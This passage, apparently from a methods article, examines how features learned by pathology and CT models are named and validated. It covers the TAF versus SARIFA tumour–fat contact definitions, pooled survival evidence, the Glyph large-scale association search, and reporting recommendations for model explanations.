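A description such as "tumour next to fat" doesn't specify how close the two must be. Another group had meanwhile defined a stricter pattern from what they saw under the microscope, which they called Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA). The pattern requires at least one tumour gland or five tumour cells to touch fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

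Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, applied this definition to the published TAF patches.

| Patches from the original study | Direct contact with fat |
|---|---|
| Closest to the cluster's centre | 25 of 25 |
| Random patches for learning | 16 of 25 |
| Patches for practice | 13 of 25 |
| Patches for the recognition test | 63 of 100 |
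| Patches outside the cluster | 0 of 125 |

Anyone who saw only the 25 central patches could reasonably have defined TAF as direct contact between tumour and fat, but more than a third of the random patches would not have fit that definition. In some of those, stroma or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In others, only mucus touched the fat, or inflammatory cells or nerve tissue looked like cancer. Naming a feature from typical examples can therefore make the name too narrow, as can naming it from extreme activations.

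Nine of the ten example images in the Monza publication also show direct contact. Its pathologists studied other TAF patches, but they may have learned a narrower pattern than the cluster contains. If so, the hazard ratios apply to the pathologists' version of TAF, and the computer's version could perform differently.

Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 colorectal cancers without direct contact between tumour cells and fat, taken from a public US collection. The 45 patients with tumour cells near fat did not have significantly shorter survival than the other 93 (P = 0.22 for overall survival). The team takes this as a sign that direct contact may drive most of the difference in survival. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect of proximity, and a stronger test would directly compare patients who have contact with those who have proximity alone.

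A precise definition may not fit every patch in a cluster. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found a similar cluster of fat and inflammatory cells linked to lymph node metastasis, but warns that such clusters can mix several visual patterns. Only 11 of 35 published patches from that cluster showed direct contact.

### Later evidence and its limits

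Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, used a survival model with a different image encoder and training cohort. Among 196 US patients, its risk scores were significantly higher for tumours with TAF and for those with direct contact, so the association is unlikely to be specific to the first model.

The stricter definition, direct contact between tumour and fat cells, has the largest body of evidence from patients. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, July 2026) combined adjusted hazard ratios from earlier studies. Direct contact had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% interval 1.55–2.01; seven cohorts, 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39–1.68; five cohorts, 4,545 patients). Results were consistent across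 cohorts, and in a Finnish study contact still predicted death from the cancer after adjustment for tumour budding.

These results make it likely that contact with fat carries prognostic information beyond the usual risk factors. But every study was retrospective, and there were too few to test for publication bias. The search used the name SARIFA, so it could have missed studies that measured the same contact under another term. Some of the meta-analysis team had helped develop the marker. The pooled figures don't validate TAF, which includes tumours that lie near fat without touching it.

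A marker of poor survival can help a doctor decide whom to treat only if the benefit of treatment differs between patients with and without the marker. In a Dutch cohort, patients with direct contact seemed to benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, while the others seemed to benefit less or not at all. The difference in benefit was not statistically significant, so the result can't yet guide treatment.

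### Searching thousands of features for discoveries

TAF was one candidate that people followed up for years. *Glyph* automates the search for many candidates at once, using sparse features from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. At one hospital site, it tested 4,285 features against 141 diagnoses recorded one to four years after the scan, or 604,185 pairs. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 pairs would pass by chance. *Glyph* divided the threshold by the number of pairs, which gives $8.28\times10^{-8}$, and kept only associations in which the feature was linked to a higher risk of the diagnosis. That left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, with roughly half of the associations coming from the images.

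| Patients | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the first site | 69.3% |
| First external site | 74.3% |
| Second external site (images and reports only) | 54.7% |

Replication used a less strict threshold, and associations are easier to confirm in larger cohorts, so these percentages partly reflect sample size. Associations can also be weaker at other sites. A feature from the reports, named after liver cirrhosis, predicted later liver cancer with an odds ratio of 2.45 per standard deviation at the first site, but 1.73 and 1.64 at the external ones. The drop may be due to differences between the patients, or to selection, since associations that pass a strict threshold tend to be overestimated. The link between cirrhosis and liver cancer is already well known, so finding it is reassuring about the method but is not a new medical finding.

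For each outcome, *Glyph* also compared its ten best features with the ten best markers from published research. In the held-out patients, 64.8% of the features' associations replicated, compared with 41.2% of the markers' associations. The median adjusted odds ratio was 1.31 for the features and 1.16 for the markers. This suggests that sparse features are a useful source of candidates. But the published markers may have been at a disadvantage, because *Glyph* had to reconstruct them from the data available.

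Replicating an association doesn't confirm that the feature is named correctly. If a CT feature named "enlarged spleen" predicts liver disease at three sites, radiologists still have to measure the spleens and repeat the analysis with those measurements. Some features respond to tubes and drains, which can predict illness reliably because doctors put them in sick patients. *Glyph* adjusts for measured confounders, and this weakened associations that reflect general illness, but unmeasured confounders can still affect the results.

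### What the pictures do for a clinician

Even an accurate panel may not help a doctor judge a prediction. The TAF experiments show that people can learn a pattern from examples and feedback, which is a different task from noticing that a model is wrong about a patient. In a controlled study by Jabbour et al. (2023), showing doctors image-based explanations did not offset the effect of a biased model. Panels of sparse features could do better or worse, so they need their own trial.

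Such a trial should randomly assign doctors to see the prediction alone or the prediction with a panel, and include cases where a planted shortcut misleads the model. It should report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because an average can hide harm. In this invented result, the model is right in 80% of cases:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with panel |
|---|---|---|
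| Doctors' accuracy when the model is right | 85% | 90% |
| Doctors' accuracy when the model is wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 80% |

The panel raises overall accuracy by two points, but only because it makes doctors follow the model more often. It makes them worse at catching the model's mistakes, although explanations are usually shown to help them do this. A third group could see a mixed panel to test whether a less flattering selection protects against this effect.

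### What to report

Readers can judge an explanation only if the researchers report how they produced it. The last column shows what Wulczyn and colleagues, who used clusters instead of sparse features, reported for TAF.

| Item | What to state | Example: TAF |
|---|---|---|
| Image collection | Patients, sites, number of patches, quality filters, overlap with training data | Tumour regions from held-out cases at one institution |
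| Selection rule | How the images were chosen, with any limit per patient | Closest to the cluster's centre, one per case, plus a random set |
| Ranking | Weight, weight × SD, contribution or another measure, and the correlation with the logit | Average risk score of the cluster's patches |
| Stability | How often each feature recurs across SAE seeds, and how often it stays in the list when patients are resampled | Similar results with cluster centres from the second test set |
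| Coverage | Share of the logit's variance that the list explains in held-out patients | 57% and 61% for ten clusters |
| Controls for names | Accuracy on new patches, including near misses, and results for control panels | 87.0% to 95.5%, against random tumour patches |
| Interventions | Ablation, refitting or image edits, with matched controls | Scores for single patches, but no ablation |
| Claim | Whether it concerns the feature's meaning, its weight, the model's reliance on the pattern or the disease | A possible prognostic pattern for others to validate |

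If the builders make a claim about the disease, they should also report the written definition, what the raters could see, how well the raters agreed, where the patients came from, and every risk factor included in the adjustment.
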